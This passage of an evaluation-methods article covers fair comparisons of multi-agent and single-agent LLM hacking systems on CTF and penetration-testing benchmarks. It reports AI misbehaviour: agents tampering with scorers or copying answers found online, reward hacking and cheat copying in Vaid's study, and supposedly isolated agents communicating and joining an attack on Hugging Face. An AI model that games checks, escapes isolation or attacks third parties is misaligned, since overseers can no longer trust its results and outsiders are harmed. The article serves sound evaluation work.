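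Shao and colleagues used it to evaluate D-CIPHER, the planner with several executors, on 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 64% of the challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48%, but Pro had the higher index. Shao and colleagues attribute this to Flash's less systematic approach and argue that such scores reveal the quality of an agent's reasoning. They may be right, but they report no comparison of the judge's scores with human experts' scores. A good solution could also get a lower index because the write-up's author didn't think of it.

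The longer version of the paper, *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), gives three detailed examples. In each, the judge gave the same score on all six criteria (1.0 for one run, 0.0 for another and 0.75 for the third), so at least in these cases, six criteria provided no more information than one. The judge's instructions also describe the system under test as a team with a planner and an executor. To compare the team with a single agent, a tester would have to rewrite these instructions, and the judge could still usually identify from the record which of the two it was grading.

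The graders with published human comparisons answer narrower questions. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) splits a penetration test into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the agent left a forbidden machine alone, and tests the judge on attacks against a practice network of five Windows machines. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.83, measured against experienced penetration testers' answers. That is accurate enough to flag runs for closer review, but probably not to confirm a difference of a few points between two systems.

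*SecRespond* (2026) reports closer agreement on the defensive task of responding after a break-in. It averages the scores of three judges from different developers. Their agreement with a security expert on 60 scoring points, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. None of the judges noticeably favoured models from its own developer.

For ExploitGym, two of the researchers labelled 58 successful runs by hand. One AI judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. In both disagreements, the second judge accepted an attack on the wrong bug, and the sample contained 28 such attacks. Only the second judge graded Claude Mythos Preview's runs, while most models' runs were cross-checked by the other judge. If the second judge made this error at the same rate on Mythos Preview's runs, about five of the model's 157 successes would be wrong,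 and it would still lead GPT-5.5.

Language models used as judges tend to give higher scores to longer and more structured answers, which is why *SecRespond* uses several judges. This bias could favor a team over a single agent, since a team often produces more text. A judge could also miss some of what a team did. When an agent in PentestJudge delegates work to a sub-agent, the record contains only the sub-agent's final response, so the judge couldn't detect an attack on a forbidden machine if the sub-agent didn't mention it. The tester has to give the judge the full log of every agent in the team.

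### Runs to discard or report separately

Some runs fail, or succeed, for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. The logs usually show which ones:

| Kind of run | Signs in the log | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | Connection errors from the first command, missing tools, empty replies from the model | Fix the fault and repeat the run |
| Refusal or safety block | The model declines, or the run stops after few or no commands | Report the number for each side, and the success rate with and without these runs |
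| Unintended route | A correct flag after an attack on a different weakness | Report as a separate count |
| Answer found online | A search for the challenge's name, then a flag with no attack before it | Count as a failure and report the number |
| Tampering with the scorer | Access to files or services that belong to the test, not the target | Count as a failure, report the number and close the gap before running more |

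**Infrastructure failures.** In one CTFJudge example, the agent had to turn numbers into a QR code and scan it. It made the image, but neither scanning tool it tried worked in the test environment. A flag-only score records this as an ordinary failure. Such faults can also affect whole cyber ranges, such as AISI's Zero Energy, which had a setup error.

The tester should repeat a run only if the fault lies outside the system under test. In *Cybench*, o1-preview often returned empty replies because the testers had limited its output to 2,000 tokens, so they rightly raised the limit. On AutoPenBench's weak-password task, GPT-4o-mini reached 55% of the milestones on average but failed all five runs because it didn't return its commands in the required format. Those runs should count as failures because the system caused the fault. The same applies when agents in a team wait for each other until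 time runs out.

A tester who checks only the multi-agent system's failed runs for faults, and repeats the faulty ones, gives that system extra attempts. The same rule for checking and repeating runs has to apply to both the multi-agent and single-agent systems, and to successful runs as well as failed ones.

**Refusals.** Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym under special access programmes that switch off the providers' safety filters, and still counted 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent used any tools. The remaining runs never got past reconnaissance, so a score from that configuration reflects the filters rather than the agent's ability.

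Refusals may also affect multi-agent and single-agent systems differently. A planner might divide an attack into steps that look harmless on their own, so that the executors refuse less often than a single agent that sees the whole plan. But a larger team also has more agents that could refuse. If a system refuses 20 of 100 runs and succeeds in 40, its success rate is 40% of all runs and 50% of the runs it didn't refuse. The 40% rate is what someone using the system as it is would get. The 50% rate is closer to what the system could do without refusals, although the tasks it refused may have been harder than the rest.

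A run can be short for reasons other than refusal. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per ExploitGym task, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it often concluded that the bug was impossible to exploit and stopped. Unless the task really is impossible, that conclusion is an error in security analysis, and the run should count as a failure.

To catch runs in which the agent found the answer online or tampered with the scoring software, the tester can find where the flag first appears in the log and check what the agent did just before. If an attack exposed the flag, the log will show commands and responses that another person can reproduce. If the flag came from an answer posted online or from a file that belongs to the scoring software, the run isn't a solution.

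### Keeping separate runs apart

Repeated attempts by a single agent are a fair comparison for a team only if the attempts can't influence one another. If the agent can read notes from its first attempt during its second, the two attempts are in effect a team effort. The single agent's success rate over several attempts may then include some benefit of cooperation, and the real team's advantage will look smaller than it is.

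Leaks can come from ordinary features of the software. Gioacchini and colleagues criticise an earlier hacking system, AutoAttacker, for storing experience from one task in a long-term memory and using it in the next. The memory could well be useful in practice, but it makes the results depend on the order of the tasks. If the tester forgets to reset a target, it can also carry information to the next agent, for example through an account that the previous agent created.

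Much larger leaks are possible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another during ExploitGym runs, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Each run needs its own fresh target, workstation and memory, with no storage or service connecting it to other runs. Giving each target a new flag, as ExploitGym does, also helps testers detect leaks, because an agent can then be caught submitting another run's flag. The absence of such a flag is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, since agents can share a method without sharing a flag.

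### Cheating that spreads within a team

Agents on a team are supposed to read each other's work, so isolation can't protect them from a teammate that cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how often agents copy a cheating teammate, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks were programming problems, not security tasks. Each included a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions told the agents not to work around it. Agents could submit correct code that failed the test, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

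Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

Part of the apparent team effect came from the wording of the prompt. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team prompt saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not get the sentence. A tester who words the prompts for teams and single agents differently could easily mistake the effect of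 the wording for an effect of teamwork.

The evidence is limited because most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. It is unclear whether hacking teams behave the same way, but they have the shared record and automatic success check that this behavior requires. If one agent finds a shortcut to the flag and writes it down, its teammates can use it on the next service. A single agent making separate attempts has to rediscover the shortcut each time. Cheating could therefore raise a team's score by more than a single agent's.

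This is a good reason to read the log of every agent in a team run, not just the log of the agent that submitted the flag. The standard for rejecting a run must still be the same for teams and single agents, or the extra scrutiny will put teams at a disadvantage. Vaid's procedure would suit a hacking comparison. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models then reviewed all of those and a random 10% of the rest, in shuffled order and with the experimental condition hidden. The random sample matters because the program can miss unexpected kinds of cheating.

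The scaffold can also make copying less likely. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. In one experiment, noting in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A hacking team's scaffold could similarly keep the word "solved" out of the shared notes until the tester has checked how the agent got the flag. That delay would also slow down an honest team, so the tester has to decide on it before the comparison starts and describe it with the results.

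## Building the single agent and the team

A developer who splits a hacking task among several agents has to decide what each agent sees and which agent chooses the next step. Teams differ so much on this that the label "multi-agent" is a poor predictor of how well a system will do. When Peng and colleagues ran 13 hacking systems on the same model, two of the multi-agent ones, VulnBot and CTFSOLVER, scored 27 and 88 out of 130 points.

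### Who sees what, and who decides

| Architecture | What each agent sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | The whole task and its own record | Each agent for itself; the scaffold keeps any success |
| Peers that vote | The whole task, its own record and sometimes the others' answers | The majority |
| Planner and executors | Planner: the whole task and the executors' summaries. Executor: one subtask | The planner |
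| Planner and specialists | As above, but each specialist also has documents and tools for one type of weakness | The planner, or a manager below it |
| Executor and checker | Executor: the whole record. Checker: a proposed step or a finished result | The executor proposes and the checker can refuse |

CTFSOLVER, which scored highest in Peng and colleagues' test, comes close to running independent copies of one agent. One agent explores the website and writes a list of suggestions. Several identical agents then follow different suggestions at the same time, and the scaffold can stop the rest once one has the flag. Peng and colleagues consider this parallel phase closer to a set of separate single agents than to collaboration.

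Voting suits questions whose answers can't be checked, so it is a poor way to choose a flag, which a program can check. If three agents each have an independent 40% chance of finding the flag, two or more will find it only 35.2% of the time, so a team that required a majority would do worse than one agent. Voting makes more sense for intermediate judgements. He et al. list one system, Red-MIRROR, that uses majority votes to verify individual turns.

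**A planner with executors.** D-CIPHER, a system for CTF challenges, works as follows, according to Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *D-CIPHER*:

1. An "auto-prompter" explores the challenge for up to five rounds, writes an opening prompt and stops.
2. The planner reads that prompt, looks around, makes a plan and delegates one task. It can run commands but has no tools for creating files or decompiling programs, which discourages it from doing the work itself.
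3. An executor starts with an empty record. It sees the challenge details and its own task, and keeps only its last five actions and their outputs in view. When it finishes, it writes a summary.
4. The planner sees only the summary. It revises the plan and starts a new executor for the next task.
5. The run ends when the planner submits the right flag or gives up, when it reaches 30 rounds, or when the agents have together spent $3.

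All the agents share one Linux container, so an executor can open files that an earlier one left. But it starts without any information about their contents unless the planner provides it.

*VulnBot* (2025) fixes more of the order in advance. Its five modules (planner, memory retriever, generator, executor and summarizer) always go through reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation in that order, and the planner decides on the tasks within each phase. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also divides the work by stage. It uses separate agents to gather information, analyse vulnerabilities and exploit them, and a searchable store of documents supplies what they need from earlier stages.

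**A planner with specialists.** *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes HPTSA ("hierarchical planning and task-specific agents"), a three-level system that looks for weaknesses in websites. A planner explores the site and decides which kinds of weakness to look for on which pages. A team manager then picks one of six agents. Four of them each specialise in one type of web weakness, one operates a vulnerability scanner, and one is a generalist. After each run, the manager reviews the results and can call the same agent again with more detailed instructions or call a different one.

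Some teams pair an executor with a checker. In Bouchari and colleagues' architecture, the checker reads each command before it runs. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system for testing web applications that checks at the end instead. Its coordinator can act on its own or delegate to "sandbox" agents with separate contexts. When the coordinator has an attack that seems to work, a validation agent carries it out and returns a pass or fail with evidence.

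### The case for dividing the work

The most common reason for using a team is memory. Shen and colleagues describe a model that scans every port on a machine while gathering information, then proposes the same scan in the next stage because it has lost the first result. Giving each agent its own context leaves more room for each part of the work. Peng and colleagues found some support for this. On hard tasks, single agents used more tokens per model call than most of the teams did.

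Specialists are meant to solve a different problem. Zhu and colleagues argue that a single agent that has started on one type of weakness finds it hard to go back and try another. In HPTSA, the manager switches between types, so each specialist can stay with the kind of attack it has documents for. A team can also search several parts of a target in parallel, and a checker can assess whether a plan is working without already being committed to it.

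None of this strictly requires a team. A single agent can summarise its record, keep a file of notes or retrieve documents when it needs them. Shen and colleagues present document retrieval as a remedy for short memory.

Dividing the work also has costs, and the records of real runs contain clear examples:

- **Information gets lost in handovers.** In one of the systems that Peng and colleagues tested, the executor told the planner too little about why it had failed. The planner then issued nearly the same task again.
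- **Agents read the same material twice.** D-CIPHER failed a cryptography challenge called collision_course partly because every new executor had to re-examine its predecessor's files, and eventually made mistakes. EnIGMA, a single agent, kept improving one script until it worked.
- **An early mistake binds everyone.** In another challenge, a misleading piece of encoded text caught the auto-prompter's attention. It wrote a prompt that led the planner and executors to focus on the wrong variables. Across the binary exploitation category, D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 12.8% of the challenges with the auto-prompter and 28.2% without it.
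- **Advice conflicts.** H-Pentest has three planners, and its executor can receive different suggestions from them at the same stage.

Good communication between agents can prevent much of this. On a reverse-engineering challenge, D-CIPHER's planner passed on each executor's findings correctly, and the last executor used them to get the flag, while EnIGMA guessed at flags and failed. LuaN1ao keeps its tasks and confirmed facts in two shared graphs that its agents read and update. It came second in Peng and colleagues' test with 83 points, while the system with the uninformative executor scored 32. The two systems differ in other ways, but Peng and colleagues' reading of the logs supports the view that shared memory was an important reason for the gap.

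### HPTSA against one GPT-4 agent

Zhu and colleagues made one of the earliest and best-known claims that a team of agents hacks better than a single agent. In 2024 they tested their team, HPTSA, on 14 real web vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4's training cutoff. The baseline was a single GPT-4 agent from the group's earlier work, and neither system received a description of the vulnerability. HPTSA succeeded in 18% of its runs, 4.3 times the baseline's rate, and exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts, 2.0 times the baseline's rate.

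Each system made five attempts at each of 14 vulnerabilities, for a total of 70 runs. The reported figures are consistent with about 13 successes for the team, across six vulnerabilities, and three for the single agent, each on a different vulnerability. It is plausible that the team performs better, but with only three single-agent successes, the ratio of the team's successes to the single agent's could easily have been 3 or 6.

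Both sides used GPT-4 and had the same number of attempts. The rest is less clear:

- **Documents.** Each HPTSA agent had five or six documents chosen for its type of weakness. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the baseline had any. When they took the documents away from HPTSA, its success rate per run fell by a factor of 2.1, so this could account for a large part of the gain.
- **Tools and account details.** One specialist had a tool for database attacks and another had the scanner. The specialists' prompts also contained information such as a user account for the site. A baseline without that login would have been locked out of some pages.
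- **Spending.** An HPTSA run cost $4.39 on average. The single agent cost $3.52 per run when it *had* the description, but Zhu and colleagues give no figure for the agent without it.
- **Tries within a run.** In one example, the manager called three specialists, and each made three tries at the site. Two of these nine tries exploited the vulnerabilities in the benchmark. In the scoring, all nine belong to one attempt.

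The last point probably explains why the team's lead halves when both sides get five attempts. Extra attempts give the single agent some of the fresh starts that HPTSA already has within each run.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the specialists with a generic hacking agent but kept the layers above it. Over five attempts, this version did 50% worse than the full team, exploiting about three vulnerabilities, the same as the single agent. It still succeeded about twice as often per run as the single agent. On this small sample, the hierarchy made success more frequent but didn't lead to exploits of new vulnerabilities. The full team exploited more vulnerabilities when it had the specialists, but the study didn't test a single agent with all the specialists' documents and tools.

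This kind of team did less well on a later benchmark, *CVE-Bench* (2025), which tested it alongside Cybench's single agent and the general-purpose agent AutoGPT on 40 real web vulnerabilities. The highest success rates among the three were 13% without a description of the vulnerability and 25% with one. The tasks differ from HPTSA's 14, so this doesn't refute the original numbers, but 42% was clearly not typical of what such teams could do on web vulnerabilities at the time.

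### D-CIPHER against two single agents

Udeshi and colleagues compared D-CIPHER with two single agents on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench. They reran the benchmark's original agent on the same models, which is better practice than copying old scores. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER solved 19.0% and the original agent 13.0%, a gain of 12 challenges. With GPT-4o, the scores were 10.5% and 6.0%. With GPT-4 Turbo, they were 6.5% and 6.0%, a difference of one challenge.

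D-CIPHER's agents extend the original agent, so their tools were similar, but D-CIPHER also had improved prompts. Its developers had chosen its prompts and features using 55 separate development challenges. They report a spending limit for D-CIPHER but neither a limit nor a cost for the baseline. Their scoring accepts a flag that appears anywhere in the agents' records.

Udeshi and colleagues took the 13.5% score for EnIGMA, the other single agent, from the EnIGMA paper. When Lee and colleagues later ran both systems themselves, EnIGMA scored higher.

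The most informative comparison is inside D-CIPHER. Udeshi and colleagues removed the planner, so that a single executor had to solve the challenge with the auto-prompter's prompt. They also tried the team without the auto-prompter. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results were:

| | With auto-prompter | Without auto-prompter |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and executors | 19.0% | 22.0% |
| One executor | 14.0% | Not tested |

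The planner and the additional executors seem to have added five points in the left column, but they added only 1.5 points with GPT-4o (10.5% against 9.0%). Most of the 4.5-point gain over the original agent must therefore have come from something else, such as better prompts.

The single executor was not tested with the ordinary prompt, which matters because the auto-prompter made the team worse. If it also made the executor worse, the executor would have scored more than 14.0% with the ordinary prompt. A fair estimate of the planner's value would compare the best version of the team with the best version of the single executor, but the table may include only the team's.

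### MAPTA's benchmark score came from one agent

MAPTA solved 80 of the 104 websites in XBOW's public set (76.9%) with GPT-5. David and Gervais state that these runs used the coordinator alone, because the challenges were simple enough for one agent. Later papers often cite the score as a multi-agent result. David and Gervais used the full team on ten real open-source applications, where it found 19 vulnerabilities.

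*AWE* (2026) compares its own system with MAPTA, which it treats as a multi-agent design. AWE solved 51.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. The two systems differ in both model and architecture, so the 25-point gap between their scores doesn't show which design is better. The gap also isn't evidence about teams, because MAPTA's score didn't come from a team.

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, matched the model. They ran three general coding agents, which are programs built to write and fix software, on the same 104 websites with GPT-5. They too list MAPTA as multi-agent and read its lead over Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a sign of what a specialised architecture can add. In fact their comparison has a single agent on each side:

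| Single agent with GPT-5 | Solved in one pass | Cost per challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | 50.0% | $0.115 |
| OpenCode | 53.4% | $0.115 |
| Codex | 67.3% | $0.266 |
| MAPTA, coordinator only | 76.9% | $0.206 |

The first three scores are averages of two passes. MAPTA's score comes from its own paper, which used different limits and different repairs to broken websites, so its exact lead is uncertain. Even without MAPTA, scores differ by 17 points depending on the choice of single agent. A team that solved 60% would easily beat Pi but lose to Codex, and its developer could truthfully report either result.

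Codex solved 77.9% over two passes combined, slightly more than MAPTA. Dhakal and colleagues take this as evidence that repetition can make up for a simpler design.

### A fair single agent

The baseline should be the best single agent that the tester can build with the resources the team had. This involves more than removing the other agents:

1. **Use the same model and settings.** When Dhakal and colleagues changed only the model in Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with a higher spending cap, its average rose from 67.3% to 92.3%. Few claims about architecture involve gains that large. If the team uses several models, the tester should try each of them in the single agent.
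2. **Give both sides the same facts, but let the wording differ.** A login, a list of targets or a hint in any team member's prompt belongs in the single agent's prompt too. Copying the team's instructions word for word can backfire, however. Codex solved 70 websites per pass with its ordinary prompt, and averaged 61 and 64 with two prompts written for security work.
3. **Offer the same tools and reference material.** The single agent should be able to use everything that any specialist can, and open documents when it needs them instead of carrying them all in its context. Since extra documents sometimes lower scores, as Peng and colleagues found, the tester should also try the agent without them.
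4. **Spend equal effort on tuning.** If the developer tried 20 versions of the team on practice tasks, the single agent should also get 20 versions on those tasks. The tester then fixes the best version of each before the main experiment.
5. **Let the single agent summarise its context.** Udeshi and colleagues note that the original NYU agent exhausts its context when the command history becomes very long. Their own executors drop old outputs. A comparison between the two partly measures this difference, which has nothing to do with the number of agents.

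How an agent summarises its work also matters. One system in Peng and colleagues' test kept only its ten latest messages and repeated work it had already done. Another began compressing its record at 6,400 tokens and lost clues before following them up. The two baselines, both plain coding agents, summarise later and keep the most recent exchanges in full. With short prompts and a standard set of hacking tools, they scored 72 and 69 points. Only four of the 13 specialised systems outscored the stronger baseline.

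A tester with little time should therefore start with a good general coding agent rather than write a simple loop. But testing only one baseline is risky, since Codex, OpenCode and Pi performed so differently with the same model. Dhakal and colleagues ran all three and kept the best. Choosing the baseline on separate tasks would be safer still, because the winner's score is usually partly due to luck, and reusing that score would bias the comparison against the team.

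### What else a new component changes

Suppose a developer adds a checker to an executor and the score rises by eight points. The second opinion may be responsible. But the checker's prompt also contains advice about hacking, its refusals cause retries, and its calls use more tokens. An ablation, which is a rerun with one part removed or replaced, can separate these effects if the replacement keeps everything except the part in question:

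| Component | What it brings besides another agent | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Advice in its prompt, additional tries | The executor reviews its own commands, with the checker's instructions and as many retries |
| Planner | Time to explore, a written plan | One agent explores, writes a plan and then carries it out in the same context |
| Fresh executors | A cleared context | One agent that summarises its record after every subtask |
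| Specialists | Documents, tools, narrower prompts | One agent with access to all the documents and tools |

Suppose the executor that reviews its own commands gains six of the eight points gained with the checker. Then the separate agent accounts for about two. A further variant, in which the scaffold prompts the executor to try again but gives no reason, would show how much of the six points came from the retries alone.

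Deleting a component is less informative, because the remaining parts may depend on it. When Zhu and colleagues removed HPTSA's hierarchy and had specialists run at random, the success rate per run fell by a factor of 13, to about one success in 70 runs, which is lower than the plain single agent's rate. This result shows that specialists need something to choose among them, not that a hierarchy makes a hacking system 13 times better. The factors for the three ablations were 13 for the hierarchy, 2.1 for the specialists and 2.1 for the documents. They would multiply to 57 if the components worked independently, but the whole system was only 4.3 times as good as the single agent.

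When two components might interact, the tester should run all four combinations with and without each, including the one missing for D-CIPHER. Each added component doubles the number of configurations, so this is practical only for the two or three components that the developer credits with the gain.

### Checking how many agents took part

A system's name doesn't show how many agents worked on a task. MAPTA's coordinator decides during the run whether to delegate. General coding agents may also start sub-agents on their own, each with a fresh context, so a baseline the tester considers a single agent can become a team partway through a difficult challenge.

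A system can also be built as a team but run as a single agent. XBow-Competition has a sub-agent for software engineering, but Peng and colleagues read the logs and found that the system never called it. CyberStrikeAI has a second agent that summarises the record when it gets too long, but its runs always ended before the record got that long. Peng and colleagues reclassified both as single agents. Without the logs, the systems' scores of 77 and 55 would have counted as results for teams.

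Even when a summarizer runs, developers disagree about whether it counts as an agent. Under the definition used here, a model call that only shortens the record isn't an agent, because it doesn't issue commands or decide on the next step. Adding a summarizer to a single agent therefore doesn't make it a multi-agent system.

For each run, the tester should count the separate contexts that issued commands and note which of them read another's output. The tester should also switch off the single agent's ability to start other agents, and can use a few pilot runs to confirm that the setting works. If the software has no such setting, the tester should report the share of baseline runs in which a sub-agent did some of the work.

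The tester should also count how often a team delegates, but shouldn't drop the runs in which it never does. A coordinator is more likely to delegate when a task is hard, so keeping only the runs with delegation would leave a harder set of tasks and make the team look worse than it is. The main comparison should include every run of each configuration and report the delegation rate next to the score. If a team delegates in only 5% of its runs, its lead over the single agent almost certainly comes from its prompts, tools or memory.

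## Counting attempts and retries

A language model's output varies from run to run, so testers run each system several times on every task and combine the results into a score. Which system wins can depend on the scoring method. Bouchari and colleagues ran a team of three agents and a single agent three times each on the same 30 tasks. The team led by 13 percentage points when a task counted only if all three runs solved it, and by 9 points in the average success rate per run. The two systems tied when one successful run out of three was enough.

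### Three scores from the same runs

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts does. Pass^k, or "pass hat k", is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

The obvious way to measure pass@3 is to make three attempts at each task and see whether any of them worked, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed making more than *k* attempts and using all of them. For a task with *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is

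$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the score for the suite is the average over all tasks. The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts, and the top is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts that all failed. (If there are fewer than *k* failures, the top is zero and the estimate is 100%.) The matching estimate for pass^k is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With *k* = 1, both reduce to the plain success rate, *c*/*n*.

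In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, Claude Mythos Preview completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Ten attempts can form 120 different groups of three. On Cooling Tower, 35 of these groups contain only failures and one contains only successes, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%, and pass^3 is 0.8%. On The Last Ones, the same calculation gives 96.7% and 16.7%. Because AISI reports the numbers of successes and attempts, readers can calculate either score for any *k* up to 10.

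The estimator works only if the *n* attempts are independent runs of the same configuration. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI-written code that use the number of test cases as *n*, even though all the tests apply to one attempt. The equivalent mistake in a hacking comparison would be to count a team's five executors as five attempts, although they work from the same plan.

The tester also has to complete all *n* attempts, including those after a success. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the tester stops at the first success or after three failures. Half the time the tester will record one success in one attempt, a quarter of the time one in two, an eighth of the time one in three, and an eighth of the time none in three. The average of *c*/*n* is then 67%, although the true rate is 50%.

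### Something has to pick the winning attempt

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of *k* attempts. One of their models solved 37.7% of programming problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% if any passing attempt counted, but 44.5% if only the model's most confident answer counted. A current model would probably judge its own answers better than one from 2021, but the two scores would still differ on any task where wrong answers look plausible.

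In a CTF challenge, the flag checker automatically identifies which attempt succeeded. In a real penetration test, three attempts may produce three different reports, only one of which describes a real weakness, and somebody has to investigate all three.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that attackers often have a reliable check anyway, because it is usually clear when an attack has opened a protected account or returned restricted data. This is convincing for attacks that end in access, but such a check doesn't help with a suspected weakness nobody has exploited yet, or when every attempt fails. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, point out that a real system may have no exploitable vulnerability, whereas CTF authors design every challenge to be solvable.

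Repeated attempts also require a target that the attacker can reset. Wei and colleagues distinguish "non-stateful" tasks, such as analysing a program on one's own computer, from "stateful" ones, in which earlier actions affect the target's condition. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, and so is a website that blocks an attacker's address after a suspicious request. They set *k* to 1 for stateful tasks. A team of agents cannot reset such a target either, and several agents guessing passwords in parallel may lock the account sooner than one agent would.

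On a benchmark with flags and fresh targets, pass@k scores single-agent and multi-agent systems fairly, but it overstates what either would achieve against a live company network. If a multi-agent system uses a validation agent to filter its findings before reporting them, as MAPTA does, the single agent should be able to use the same validator to choose among its attempts.

### The *Second Look* study

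Bouchari and colleagues took their 30 tasks from XBOW's public set of vulnerable websites. The tasks cover 14 types of weakness, and XBOW's labels put 10 at easy, 16 at medium and 4 at hard. XBOW has not published solutions, so the researchers solved all 30 by hand to be able to follow what the agents did. They tested three architectures with GPT-5:

- **Executor.** One agent explores the site, makes a plan and carries it out.
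- **Executor and checker.** A second agent scores the reason for each command and can send the command back. It sees each action in isolation, so it can't tell whether the attack as a whole makes sense.
- **Planner, executor and checker.** A planner first explores the site and writes a plan, which both of the other agents receive.

Each architecture had three independent runs per task, with at most 50 steps per run. All three solved 19 of the 30 tasks at least once. The study reports how many tasks each architecture solved in exactly one, two and three runs, which is enough to calculate the other scores:

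| Architecture | Tasks solved in 1, 2 and 3 runs | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 5, 2, 12 | 50.0% | 57.8% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Executor and checker | 2, 3, 14 | 55.6% | 61.1% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Planner, executor and checker | 1, 2, 16 | 58.9% | 62.2% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Pass@2 is the share of tasks solved by at least one of two runs, averaged over every possible pair of the three runs. If only one of the three runs solved a task, two of the three possible pairs include it, so the task counts as two-thirds. A task with two or three successes counts fully, because every pair includes at least one. For the executor, this gives (5 × 2/3 + 2 + 12)/30, or 57.8%.

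The full team's lead over the executor is 8.9 points at *k* = 1, 4.4 at *k* = 2 and zero at *k* = 3. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that the additional agents improve reliability but not peak capability. The results fit that conclusion, but the counts are small. The team succeeded in 53 of 90 runs and the executor in 45.

The tie at 19 may be partly due to the test environment. Three of the tasks involve cross-site scripting, in which the attacker gets a victim's browser to run malicious code, and none of the agents had a browser. The planner recognised the weakness in all three, but the attacks failed every time. Another task requires several actions at almost the same moment, and the agents could issue only one command at a time. Neither more attempts nor more agents can make up for a missing tool. The planner identified the right weakness in 23 tasks, and the team exploited 19 of them.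 Three of the other four were the cross-site scripting tasks, so with a browser the team might have solved more tasks than the executor at *k* = 3 as well, or the executor might have solved them too.

The team was also slower, averaging 926 seconds per run compared with 337 for the executor, so three executor runs in a row take only slightly longer than one team run. Someone with a fixed amount of time and a flag checker would therefore choose between the executor's 63.3% and the team's 58.9%. A fixed budget would make the comparison more favorable to the team, because its runs were cheaper.

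Bouchari and colleagues also tested a fourth system, Anthropic's general coding agent claude-code, with Claude Opus 4.5. It too solved 19 of the 30 tasks, and they describe its performance as comparable to that of their own architectures. But claude-code ran only once per task, because its usage limit allowed about three tasks a day. Its 19 is therefore a pass@1 result, which two more passes could have raised but not lowered, while the other three systems' totals are best-of-three results. In an average single pass, the executor solved 15 tasks, the executor and checker 16.7, and the full team 17.7.

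Claude-code also used a different model, so this result doesn't show that its scaffold is better. When the researchers changed only their executor's model, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the number of tasks solved rose from 9 to 19. The comparison also isn't strictly between a single agent and teams, because claude-code can start sub-agents, although it rarely did.

### When a lead shrinks as attempts increase

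A lead can also disappear with repeated attempts in comparisons that don't involve teams. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a model before and after additional training on about 500 office and customer service tasks. The trained version scored 4 to 15 points higher on single attempts, depending on the type of business. At *k* = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at *k* = 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. They interpret this as a sign that the training mostly made the model more likely to succeed on tasks it could already solve.

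The same reasoning separates two possible benefits of a team. If a checker only keeps an executor on task, the executor will sometimes stay on task without it, and with enough attempts a single agent will match the team's score. But if a task needs two discoveries that one agent practically never makes in the same run, a team that can combine them will keep its lead however large *k* becomes. To tell these benefits apart, testers should plot both sides' scores against *k* instead of choosing one value.

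The most relevant value depends on the consequences of failure. A CTF player loses little by trying again. An intruder who triggers an alarm on the first attempt may not get a second, so pass@1 is the better measure in that case. For a company that relies on an automated test before each software release, success in all *k* attempts is more relevant, and Bouchari and colleagues' team did best on this measure.

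### Why pass@1 can't predict pass@3

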